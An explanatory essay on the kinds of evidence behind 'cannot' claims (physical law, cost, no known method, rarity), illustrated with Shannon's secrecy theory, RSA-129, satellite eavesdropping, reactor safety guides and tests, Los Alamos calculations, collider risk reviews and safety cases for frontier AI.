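# Kinds of "cannot" claims: physical impossibility, excessive cost, no known method and low frequency

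## What a "cannot" claim says and what it can rest on

A "cannot" claim is a statement that a given actor, with given means and within a given time, is unable to produce a given result. Engineers, cryptographers and, more recently, AI developers make such claims, and people rely on them when deciding what to build, send or release. The reasons behind these claims differ a good deal. For example, a sender could say "Nobody can read this message", and be believed, in four different situations.

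Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) defines a cipher as perfectly secret if intercepting the scrambled text leaves every possible message exactly as probable as it was before, so that P(M | E) = P(M) for every message M and every intercepted text E. A cipher meets this standard if it scrambles each message with a perfectly random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. An enemy who intercepts the text then learns nothing about the message, even with unlimited time and manpower.

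Or suppose the key is short enough that the enemy could eventually find it by trying every possibility. Shannon calculated how long that would take for a cipher with 26! keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1, the number of ways to rearrange the alphabet). A machine that tested one key every microsecond would take about 3 × 10¹² years on average to find the right one, so the search is possible in principle but far too long for anyone to carry out.

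A third sender has invented a new cipher. Capable people have tried to break it with every technique they know, and all have failed. The sender's confidence rests only on those failed attempts, because there is no theorem showing that the cipher is secure and no estimate of how many years it would take to break.

The last sender sends the message unencrypted over a channel that, as far as the sender knows, hardly anyone taps. Many users of communications satellites were in this position until recently, and some still are. In *Don't Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a consumer-grade dish in La Jolla, California, to scan 39 geostationary satellites over seven months. Half of the links they examined carried unencrypted internet traffic, including phone calls, text messages and data from utilities' control systems.

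### The parts of the claim

A complete "cannot" claim has five parts: who is unable, what they are unable to do, what means they have, how long the inability will last, and how confident the speaker is. Speakers usually leave most of these out.

In the satellite case, "nobody" never included intelligence agencies, which can capture large amounts of satellite traffic using equipment that several companies sell. People had assumed that interception on this scale needed equipment of that class. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a listening station at US$600, while their university, UC San Diego, gives $800 in *The Sky is Full of Secrets*. But the team also had to write software to decode seven sets of transmission protocols, five of which, as far as they knew, no public research had ever described. Without that software, someone with the same dish would have got very little.

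"Read" also needs defining. A cipher hides what a message means, not that it was sent. Shannon set aside invisible ink and other ways of concealing a message's existence as a separate, mainly psychological, problem. He required a practical cipher only to delay the enemy until the information was obsolete. That might take a day for an order to attack and a lifetime for the name of an informer.

Researchers who write about AI risk have had to fill in these blanks explicitly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds its argument from "risk models", each of which includes an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In one example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice would. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues,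 2024) sets the time limit with a "deployment window", the period for which the system operates before regulators have to reassess it.

These writers differ on how much confidence a "cannot" claim needs. Clymer and colleagues offer 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance that the AI systems cause a catastrophe during the window. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a limit of 10⁻⁷ per year on the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Both figures are illustrations and concern disasters of roughly similar size, but for a one-year window they differ by a factor of ten thousand. Goemans and colleagues decline to give a number because, they argue, nobody can yet evaluate such thresholds reliably. That is probably more honest while the evidence consists mostly of test results, but readers then have to guess how much certainty "cannot"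 implies.

### Which facts "can" holds fixed

David Lewis argued in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) that to call something possible is to say that it is compatible ("compossible") with certain facts. The unstated parts of a claim matter because the context settles, often loosely, which facts those are. Lewis wrote that he could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, because nothing about his larynx or nervous system prevented it. He also wrote that he could not speak Finnish, because he had never learnt it. Both statements are true, since the first takes only his anatomy into account and the second also includes his lack of training.

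The same shift happens with ciphers. If we consider only the intercepted text and the number of keys, an enemy can read a message under any short-key cipher by trying every key. If we also consider the speed of his machines and the length of his life, he cannot try enough keys to read it. Two people who disagree about whether a cipher "can be broken" may therefore agree on every fact and differ only over which facts to consider.

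Another of Lewis's examples applies to the satellites. A sniper with a fine rifle, a clear line of fire and plenty of practice fails to hit his target because, say, a noise distracts him. He was able to hit it but was unlucky, and we do not ordinarily treat the fact that something did not happen as a reason why it could not have happened. By that standard, other people could have listened to the satellites. The users were relying on a guess about what other people would bother to do, and "cannot" is a misleading word for that.

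Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, reads "compossible" in Lewis's account as "logically compatible" and objects to the account using the Finnish example. Lewis can't speak Finnish relative to the fact that he has never learnt it, but there is no contradiction in someone's speaking a language he never learnt. The objection seems right against the strict reading. It no longer applies if the facts held fixed include ordinary regularities about how people come to speak languages. In engineering, they have to include such regularities, since hardly any practical "cannot" claim follows from logic alone.

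### The four grounds and the evidence for each

The ground of a cannot claim is the kind of reason it rests on: law or proof, cost, no known method, or rarity.

An impossibility claim rests on physical law or mathematical proof. It needs a derivation that others can check line by line, and some reason to think that the premises hold in the case at hand. In Shannon's set-up, for example, the key must reach the receiver by a route the enemy can't tap, such as a messenger. His theorem applies to the cipher and can't establish whether anyone will stop and search the messenger.

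A cost claim is a claim that the best known method needs more resources than the attacker has. It requires estimates of what the attack needs and what the attacker has, and the difference between them is the margin. The figure of 3 × 10¹² years gives an enormous margin against blind search, which is all Shannon meant it to measure. (The figure should be about twice as large, since Shannon took 26! to be 2 × 10²⁶ and it is closer to 4 × 10²⁶, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Simple substitution, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, also has 26! keys, yet amateurs quickly solve it in newspaper puzzles. They count letters instead of trying keys one by one. E is common in English and Q is not, and in a cryptogram of 200 letters that count alone cuts the number of candidate keys by a factor of about a trillion. A cost estimate is only as reliable as the assurance that it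 covers the most efficient method, so most cost claims include a second claim, that nobody knows a more efficient one.

That second claim is a no-known-method claim, meaning that people have searched for a method and found none. The failed search is stronger evidence if it was likely to find a method had one existed. A few months of determined work by people who have broken similar ciphers is therefore better evidence than ten years in which nobody looked. Shannon observed that many systems built to resist every known attack were later broken by new techniques, which people developed in response to those systems. One of his remedies was to design a cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious. Past failures to find a quick solution to that problem then also count as evidence that the cipher is hard to break. This is better evidence than there is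 for a cipher that only its inventor has examined, but unless someone proves that the older problem has no quick solution, the claim still rests on a failed search.

A rarity claim is a claim that an event is so infrequent that one may treat it as not happening. It needs a count of how often the event has occurred and a rough idea of how often it could have, or failing that, an estimate from someone in a position to judge. The satellite users had neither. A sender can't detect a dish that only receives, so years without a known case of eavesdropping were weak evidence that nobody was eavesdropping. Aaron Schulman, one of the researchers, told WIRED in *Satellites Are Leaking the World's Secrets* that the users had assumed nobody would ever check, and that this "was their method of security."

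### Becoming false and being found false

People say a security claim is "broken" in two situations that call for different responses. In one, the claim was true and the world changed. Computers become faster and cheaper until an attacker can afford a key search that was impractical when the cipher was new. "Nobody can read it" then stops being true of an intercepted message in an enemy's archive, although the message itself hasn't changed. Lewis discusses this under the name "Cambridge change", in which a sentence about something goes from true to false while the thing stays the same. His example is a number that stops being the exchange rate between pounds and dollars.

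In the other situation, the claim was false all along and someone finds out. The phone calls that Zhang and colleagues picked up were already readable before the dish went up in La Jolla. Research teams in Europe had reported unencrypted satellite traffic from 2019 onwards, on a smaller scale. According to UC San Diego, T-Mobile quickly turned on encryption once the researchers notified it, and Walmart and the telecommunications company KPU have done so too. Encryption protects later traffic but not what the satellites had already broadcast across much of a continent.

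When a claim fails because the world has changed, those who relied on it were right to do so at the time, and anyone who tracked the price of computing could have seen the change coming. A claim that was false all along fails without any such warning, and everything sent in reliance on it was exposed for as long as it was in use. Both kinds of failure can be combined into a single hazard rate, the chance per year that someone overturns a claim that has held so far, but a user can't tell from the rate alone whether to worry only about next year's messages or about last year's as well.

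A correct derivation does not go out of date, so when an impossibility claim fails, either the proof contains a mistake or a premise did not hold. No-known-method claims are less clear because they tend to combine two statements. If somebody finds an easy way to break a cipher, "nobody knows how to break this cipher" may have been true until then, but "there is no easy way to break this cipher", which is what the user cared about, was false from the day the designer finished the cipher.

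The satellite study found that an old assumption was false. It also reduced the skill that future listeners will need, because the team released its decoding software.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Aviation and other dangerous industries have since adopted them too. The developer has the burden of proof and, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. For the most capable AI models, the simplest safety case argument is the inability argument, which holds that the system is too weak to cause the harm even with its restrictions removed. Clymer and colleagues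 ask that it hold even for a model running on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. In Lewis's terms, the facts held fixed are facts about the model and deliberately exclude the developer's safeguards. These writers call an argument that includes the safeguards a control argument. Developers support an inability argument mainly with proxy tasks, which are chosen so that a model that fails them should be unable to do the real harm.

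Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, think the AI versions rely too heavily on such tests. They object that a developer ends up calling a system safe because the developer could find nothing wrong with it at release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that the tests before release are one step in a much longer argument.

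## Claims that rest on physical law or mathematical proof

Shannon's estimate for a blind key search depended on the speed of one machine. Computers are now much faster, and an attacker can run many of them at once. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for the same search regardless of the machine's speed, but for shorter keys that minimum is too low to protect anyone.

### The energy needed to count through the keys

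In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy (roughly, a measure of how many states it might be in) falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses. At temperature T, that takes at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

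Now take a computer that tries every possible 256-bit key. There are 2²⁵⁶ of them, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. If the computer erases only one bit per key and does everything else for free, it needs

2²⁵⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ J.

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the search would use its entire output for nearly 3 × 10²² years. The Sun has perhaps five billion years left before it exhausts the hydrogen in its core. Two possible savings would make no practical difference. An attacker finds the key halfway through on average, which halves the energy needed. Cooling the computer to 2.7 K, the temperature of outer space, reduces the energy by a factor of about 110, and cooling it further would take at least as much energy as it saved.

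For a key half as long, at 128 bits, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁸ joules, or 270 terawatt-hours, which is around 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. Physical law does not rule out this search. Real computers use far more energy per key than Landauer's minimum, so the search may still be beyond any attacker's budget, but that is a claim about cost rather than physical law.

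Even for 256 bits, the energy calculation assumes that the computer erases information. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a machine can in principle carry out any computation without erasing anything, if every step can run backwards. Landauer's limit sets no minimum energy for such steps. Nobody has built a reversible computer anywhere near the required scale. It would still need about 10⁷⁷ steps, but showing that there isn't enough time for them would require a separate argument.

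The other gap, which matters more in practice, is that an attacker may not need to count through the keys at all. Puzzle solvers break simple substitution ciphers without trying all 26! keys. Nobody knows such a shortcut for well-designed ciphers, though Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key. Physics can therefore rule out a blind search by a conventional computer, but the conclusion that the cipher is safe also relies on a no-known-method claim.

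### The proof for the one-time pad

The one-time pad is a cipher whose key is random, never reused and as long as the message. Shannon's proof of its secrecy covers every method of attack because it concerns the information in the intercepted text, not the work an enemy does on it. The message M and the key K are strings of n bits. Each bit of the scrambled text E is 0 where M and K agree and 1 where they differ, so E = M ⊕ K.

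For any message and any scrambled text, exactly one key turns the one into the other, namely K = M ⊕ E. All 2ⁿ keys are equally likely, whatever the message, so P(E | M) = 2⁻ⁿ for every M. Since this is the same for every message, the overall probability P(E) is also 2⁻ⁿ. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) / P(E) = P(M),

which is Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy.

Suppose 1111 means "attack" and 0000 means "retreat", and the enemy intercepts 0110. The key was 1001 if the message was "attack" and 0110 if it was "retreat", and the sender was equally likely to have drawn either key. Trying every key only gives the enemy a list of every possible message, and a faster computer would only produce the same list sooner.

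Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. After an interception, every message must still be possible, so for each message some key must turn it into the intercepted text. No key can do this for two different messages, or the receiver couldn't tell which one the sender meant. Ciphers with short reusable keys, which protect nearly all everyday traffic, therefore can't have perfect secrecy.

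The proof depends on each of its conditions. If the key is not uniformly random, P(E | M) differs from one message to another and the intercepted text reveals something about the message. If the sender uses a key twice, the enemy can combine the two scrambled texts and the key cancels out: E₁ ⊕ E₂ = M₁ ⊕ M₂. Ordinary language is regular enough that a codebreaker can often recover both messages from this. During the Second World War, Soviet suppliers printed some pad pages twice, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read parts of many Soviet cables. The proof was correct, but it did not apply to messages encrypted with reused pages.

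The proof covers only secrecy. In the example, an enemy who can alter the text in transit flips all four bits of 0110 and sends on 1001. If the sender wrote "attack", the receiver reads "retreat", so the enemy has reversed the order without learning what it was.

### When a reactor designer may call an accident impossible

Engineers rarely have a mathematical proof that something is impossible, but nuclear engineers have rules about what they may call impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out these rules in 2024 in *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, a safety guide also known as SSG-88. They apply to accidents that could release radioactive material too early or in too large a quantity for limited emergency measures outside the plant to protect people, and whose consequences no reasonably practicable means could mitigate. The designer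 must "practically eliminate" these accidents, which means showing that the sequence of events is either physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely.

The IAEA prefers designers to demonstrate physical impossibility but expects this to succeed only in very specific cases. The designer has to show that the laws of nature, given the reactor's inherent characteristics, make the accident sequence impossible. The demonstration can't rely on active components or operator actions. This restriction is sensible because a pump may not start and an operator may make a mistake, so an argument that relies on either can show only that the sequence is unlikely.

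The guide's annex rules out one accident on physical grounds in one type of reactor but not in another. If the core of a pressurised-water reactor melts while the cooling system is still at high pressure, molten fuel can spray into the containment building and violently heat the air inside. Designers install valves, typically opened by operators, to lower the pressure first, and then argue that the accident is extremely unlikely. In a pressurised heavy-water reactor, the fuel sits in separate pressure tubes that would fail rapidly once the fuel became very hot, so the pressure would drop before much of the core had melted. The annex therefore treats the accident as physically impossible in this type of reactor. No comparable argument rules out a sudden rupture of the main reactor vessel in a pressurised-water plant, so the designer has to rely on suitable steel, careful manufacture and inspections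 throughout the life of the plant.

The "extremely unlikely" option is a claim of low frequency, and the IAEA does not let a designer establish it with a probability alone. The claim must rest primarily on engineering analysis, with probabilities in support. A plant that meets its numerical target may still need further protection if that is reasonably practicable. For example, a low probability of core damage does not justify leaving the containment unprotected against a damaged core. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of 10⁻⁷ per year for AI disasters is a similar target, and under the nuclear standard a developer who met it would still need engineering analysis and any further protection that was reasonably practicable.

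The guide carefully distinguishes the two options, but "practically eliminated" is an unfortunate name for both because someone who hears only that phrase can't tell whether the claim rests on a law of nature or an estimate of reliability.

### The loss-of-cooling tests at Shidaowan

Engineers have rarely tested a claim of this kind at full commercial size, but they have done so at the HTR-PM, a reactor plant at Shidaowan in the Chinese province of Shandong. GRS, Germany's reactor safety organisation, explains the claim in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*: the fuel should never exceed its design temperature, even if no cooling or shutdown system works. The IAEA wrote its guide mainly for water-cooled reactors, so the guide's terms apply only loosely to the HTR-PM, which is cooled by helium.

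A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fission products are still decaying. Most reactors need pumps to carry that heat away. The HTR-PM produces much less power per cubic metre, so the heat can escape passively before the fuel becomes too hot. The chain reaction also weakens as the core warms up. The fuel comes in spheres 60 mm across. Each sphere contains 10,000 to 20,000 particles of uranium dioxide coated in layers of carbon and silicon carbide, which can withstand very high temperatures.

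According to Power Magazine, the tests took place in August 2023 on one of the plant's two reactors and in September on the other. Operators ran each reactor at 200 megawatts of heat, out of a maximum of 250, and then switched off its power supply, which stopped the helium blowers and water pumps. They had also isolated the steam generators, so no heat could leave that way. The reactors cooled down on their own. *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*, in The Chemical Engineer, quotes the Tsinghua University team describing this as the first demonstration of inherent safety on a commercial scale. Earlier tests had used reactors of 45 megawatts or less. Small cores are easier to cool because a core generates heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface.

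The tests confirmed only that the heat remaining after a shutdown from 80% power escapes without pumps. They did not cover the whole claim. The power cut triggered an emergency shutdown, so the shutdown rods went into the core as normal, and the plant kept the helium pressure under control to protect equipment.

Tests at other reactors provide some of the missing evidence. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, stopped all the helium circulators of its HTTR test reactor at full power and deliberately kept the control rods out. The core temperature rose briefly, and then the reactor stabilised. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss of forced coolant LOFC joint project extended to 2027* lists three such tests, including one at 9 megawatts in which the cooling system around the vessel was also off. But the HTTR produces only 30 megawatts at full power and uses fuel blocks instead of spheres. *Preparation,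 conduct, and experimental results of the AVR loss-of-coolant accident simulation test* describes how the operators of the AVR, a small German pebble-bed reactor, simulated the loss of the coolant itself. For the HTR-PM, that case rests on calculation, although GRS considers the calculation simple. Together these results make the claim about melting convincing, but no reactor of commercial size has passed all the tests.

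A reactor whose core can't melt can still have other accidents. The water in the HTR-PM's steam generators is at a higher pressure than the helium, so a leak could push water or steam into the core, where it would speed up the chain reaction and corrode the graphite. Air could also get in and damage the core, although GRS says that a significant amount would enter early only if two leaks happened at once, which is relatively unlikely. This part of the safety argument rests on rarity rather than physical law. GRS therefore says that the HTR-PM has inherently safe characteristics but is not an "inherently safe reactor". In the early 1990s, the IAEA advised against using that phrase without qualification.

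### Two calculations from Los Alamos

Two calculations by nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos show how much an impossibility claim depends on the treatment of an unchecked premise.

During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off runaway fusion in the atmosphere. He took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, according to John Horgan's interview with Bethe, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Teller and two colleagues argued against the possibility in a report numbered LA-602. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen nuclei would release in hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. They concluded, in a summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that the losses are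 larger at every temperature, so the reaction would die out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The report used the most dangerous value wherever there was doubt, so it assumed that nuclei react practically whenever they collide with enough energy. It also assumed that the reaction products leave all their energy on the spot, where it would do most to keep the reaction going. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains, though the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at around a hundred billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and a larger fireball would also lose energy as electrons transferred it to light.

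These assumptions protected the conclusion against many errors. The physicists counted nearly every collision as a reaction, which probably allowed for any way nitrogen nuclei could fuse that they hadn't listed. But the assumptions could not cover a kind of burning that the physicists had not imagined. The report acknowledged that possibility, called it distant and recommended more experiments. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain, together with a bomb of 20 million megatons.

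In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, most likely about 6, but the actual yield was 15. They expected the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and treated the lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as inert. But fast neutrons split lithium-7 too, producing tritium and another neutron. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

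Bravo's designers wanted the most likely yield, not a proof that anything was impossible, and for that purpose it is normal to leave out a reaction believed to be negligible. But people planned the test around the forecast, so in effect they relied on a claim that the bomb could not produce 15 megatons. LA-602 had assumed the worst about a reaction that nobody had measured, whereas Bravo's designers assumed that an unmeasured reaction contributed nothing. Both groups understood the general theory well. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) classifies Bravo as a failure of the model, meaning the choice of what to calculate, rather than of the theory or the arithmetic.

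### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Ord and colleagues were writing about catastrophes to which scientists assign extremely low probabilities. They pointed out that such a figure is conditional on the scientists' argument being sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The case where the argument is sound adds about 10⁻⁹ to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly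 all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

For an impossibility claim, P(X | A) is zero, so only the second term remains, and a larger derived margin does not reduce it. For the 256-bit key, it would not matter if the Sun's output were slightly higher than astronomers think. Almost all the doubt is about whether the attacker has to count through the keys.

The chance that a scientific argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals do. The true rate of serious flaws could be higher, since not every flawed paper is retracted. But these figures come from biomedical research, and a short calculation that hundreds of physicists have checked should be less likely to be wrong. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating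 the chance of error separately for the theory, the model and the calculation. Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He based it on the flow of heat out of the planet, before anyone knew that radioactive decay supplied additional heat.

The weak point of the formula is P(X | ¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Retraction statistics don't measure this, because a mistake in a proof that the world is safe does not usually mean that it is in danger. The paper that proposes the formula concedes that people have very little idea what value to use. The formula is therefore much more useful for finding where the doubt lies than for measuring it. It also shows why extremely small estimates mean little, since nobody could be sure enough of the arguments behind them. For example, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain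 Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the risk from particle colliders.

### Cosmic rays as independent evidence

Critics of two large colliders, the RHIC on Long Island and the LHC near Geneva, feared that collisions might create a black hole, a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself, or a bubble in which the vacuum changes state. Reviewers of these dangers could not derive the answer from established physics alone, because colliders exist to explore physics not yet established, so they also used evidence from cosmic rays. Particles from space have been striking the Moon, the stars and the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, many with more energy than any collider can provide. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, astronomers should see the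 results.

This evidence holds even if the list of possible reactions is incomplete, so it guards well against the kind of mistake Bravo's designers made. It does depend on natural collisions matching artificial ones, and the match is imperfect. Anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon keeps moving fast and may pass straight through, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave something almost at rest. For the RHIC, one group of physicists addressed this by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space, whose products would slow down and eventually end up inside new stars. They put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, which is far larger than the risk being estimated.

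In 2005, when the RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a different problem. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Even if planets were constantly being destroyed, any remaining observers would be on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using the Earth's age, because if destruction were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier than ours. They calculated that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² per year, so the reassuring conclusion still held.

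In their 2008 review of the risk from black holes at the LHC, Steven Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments, each covering the case in which the previous one fails. They argued first that several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would decay at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without harming it. Stable, neutral black holes would either consume the Earth so slowly that it would reach the end of its natural life first, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. The evidence from those stars also avoids Tegmark and Bostrom's objection, since people on Earth would be here to notice if the stars were missing.

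In the formula, a second argument helps to the extent that it can be right when the first is wrong. If two fully independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still one in a thousand, the total returns to about 10⁻⁹. The layers of argument in the black hole review share some physics, so they can't be fully independent, but the evidence from white dwarfs would remain even if the theory of black hole decay were wrong.

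Ord and colleagues accepted that the layers made the case much stronger but did not think it sufficient. They supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and nobody had offered a reason to think it was that low. Physicists found gaps in the argument more than once, and the conclusion held after each repair. This suggests that the chance of disaster given a flaw is small, but there are too few such cases to show that it is below 0.15%.

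## Claims that an attack would cost too much

Almost none of the encryption in everyday use has a proof like Shannon's. Cryptographers instead call breaking it "computationally infeasible", meaning that an attacker limited to a given amount of computation, using the best known algorithm, has only a negligible chance of success. Against a cipher with a 128-bit key and no known weakness, for example, the best an attacker can do is try one key after another. An attacker who can make 2⁸⁰ trials has a chance of 2⁸⁰ ÷ 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸ of finding the key, or about one in 280 trillion. With 2¹²⁷ trials, the chance is one in two. "Infeasible" therefore means little unless the claim specifies how much computation the attacker can do.

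RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring. The receiver picks two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product n. Anyone can use n to encrypt a message. Decrypting it requires a number that is easy to calculate from p and q but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to calculate without them. In RSA-2048, n is 2,048 bits long, or 617 decimal digits. Preneel (2026) notes in *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* that NIST, the American standards agency, rates the security of RSA-2048 at 112 bits. This means the best known attack with an ordinary computer takes roughly as much computation as trying 2¹¹² keys.

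The words "best known" introduce two no-known-method claims. The first is that nobody knows a much faster way to factor. Nobody has found a useful minimum for the number of steps factoring takes, comparable to Landauer's limit on energy. A proof that no fast algorithm exists is unlikely to come soon, because it would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The second is that nobody knows how to read RSA messages without factoring n. Atkins, Graff and colleagues noted in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* that nobody had published a faster way, which is weaker than showing that none exists.

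### The 129-digit challenge

Their paper describes how they solved a puzzle that RSA's inventors set in *Scientific American* in August 1977. The inventors published an encrypted message and a 129-digit n, now known as RSA-129, and offered $100 to the first person to decrypt the message. Rivest estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years (4 × 10¹⁶). He assumed the best algorithm then known and a computer that could multiply two such numbers and take the remainder in a nanosecond.

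Atkins and colleagues factored RSA-129 on 2 April 1994 with a method called the quadratic sieve. The method involves finding two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by n, the number to be factored. Then n divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y), and about half the time x − y shares exactly one of the two primes with n. To construct such a pair, the team needed millions of smaller pieces called relations. They announced that about 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries had spent eight months collecting them. A parallel computer then took 45 hours to find combinations of relations that gave matching squares, and the fourth combination they tried produced the primes. If the volunteers had stopped halfway, they would almost certainly have found no factors, so half the work gives much less than half the chance of success with this method.

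Better algorithms account for the whole gap between Rivest's estimate and the result. Rivest had assumed a machine that Atkins and colleagues rate at about 3 million mips (millions of instructions per second). The volunteers' 1,600 machines did about 5,000 mips-years of work in eight months, a combined speed of roughly 8,000 mips. Rivest's machine could have done the same work in less than a day. The better algorithms therefore also made up for hardware more than 300 times slower than he had assumed.

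Faster and more numerous machines do matter if the comparison starts from a real computer of 1977. A VAX-11/780, which went on sale that year and conventionally counts as one mips, would have needed about 10²³ years with Rivest's algorithm. The volunteers needed eight months, a speedup of about 2 × 10²³. Their machines were on average about 5 times faster than the VAX, after allowing for the hours when their owners were using them. There were 1,600 machines, and better algorithms contributed the remaining factor of about 2 × 10¹⁹.

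These figures are rough. Atkins and colleagues admit that their conversion into mips-years involves "energetic handwaving". Rivest may also have added an extra zero to his estimate of 40 quadrillion years, since the fastest method with a published analysis in 1977 gives 4 quadrillion, and he could not remember how he had reached his figure. Correcting that error would make the contribution from algorithms ten times smaller, but still enormous.

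Most of the margin disappeared very quickly. In 1978 RSA's inventors published a formula for the running time of a newer algorithm by Richard Schroeppel. Taken at face value, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations for RSA-129, or 20 years on the imaginary machine. Atkins and colleagues warn against reading it this way because it leaves out a correction that nobody can calculate exactly. But the correction would have to be extraordinarily large to bring the estimate back to quadrillions of years.

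Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years corresponds to about 1.3 × 10³³ (2¹¹⁰) multiplications. RSA-129 therefore had almost the same nominal security in 1977 as RSA-2048 has now. The rating for RSA-2048 is based on more evidence, because few people had worked seriously on factoring in 1977, whereas experts have been trying since about 1990 to beat the number field sieve, the algorithm the rating assumes.

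Atkins and colleagues estimated that the quadratic sieve would need at least 500,000 mips-years to break one of the 512-bit keys then in common use. They expected the newer number field sieve to do better and advised against any firm prediction. In 1999 another team used the number field sieve to break a 512-bit key in about 8,000 mips-years. By 2015, factoring RSA-129 took about a day and $30 of rented computing.

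### Estimates for a quantum attack

In the year that RSA-129 was factored, Peter Shor published an algorithm that would factor large numbers quickly on a quantum computer. To factor n, the algorithm uses a number a that has no factor in common with it. Dividing successive powers of a by n gives remainders that repeat. For n = 15 and a = 7, they are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4 and so on, with a period of 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49. The number below it, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number above it, 50, shares the factor 5. This uses the same fact about squares as the quadratic sieve. For a 617-digit n, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can hold many powers in superposition and make them interfere so that a measurement gives information about the period.

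A version of the algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many web connections and Bitcoin with keys of only 256 bits. Since 1994, the claim that nobody can break these systems has depended on nobody having a large enough quantum computer.

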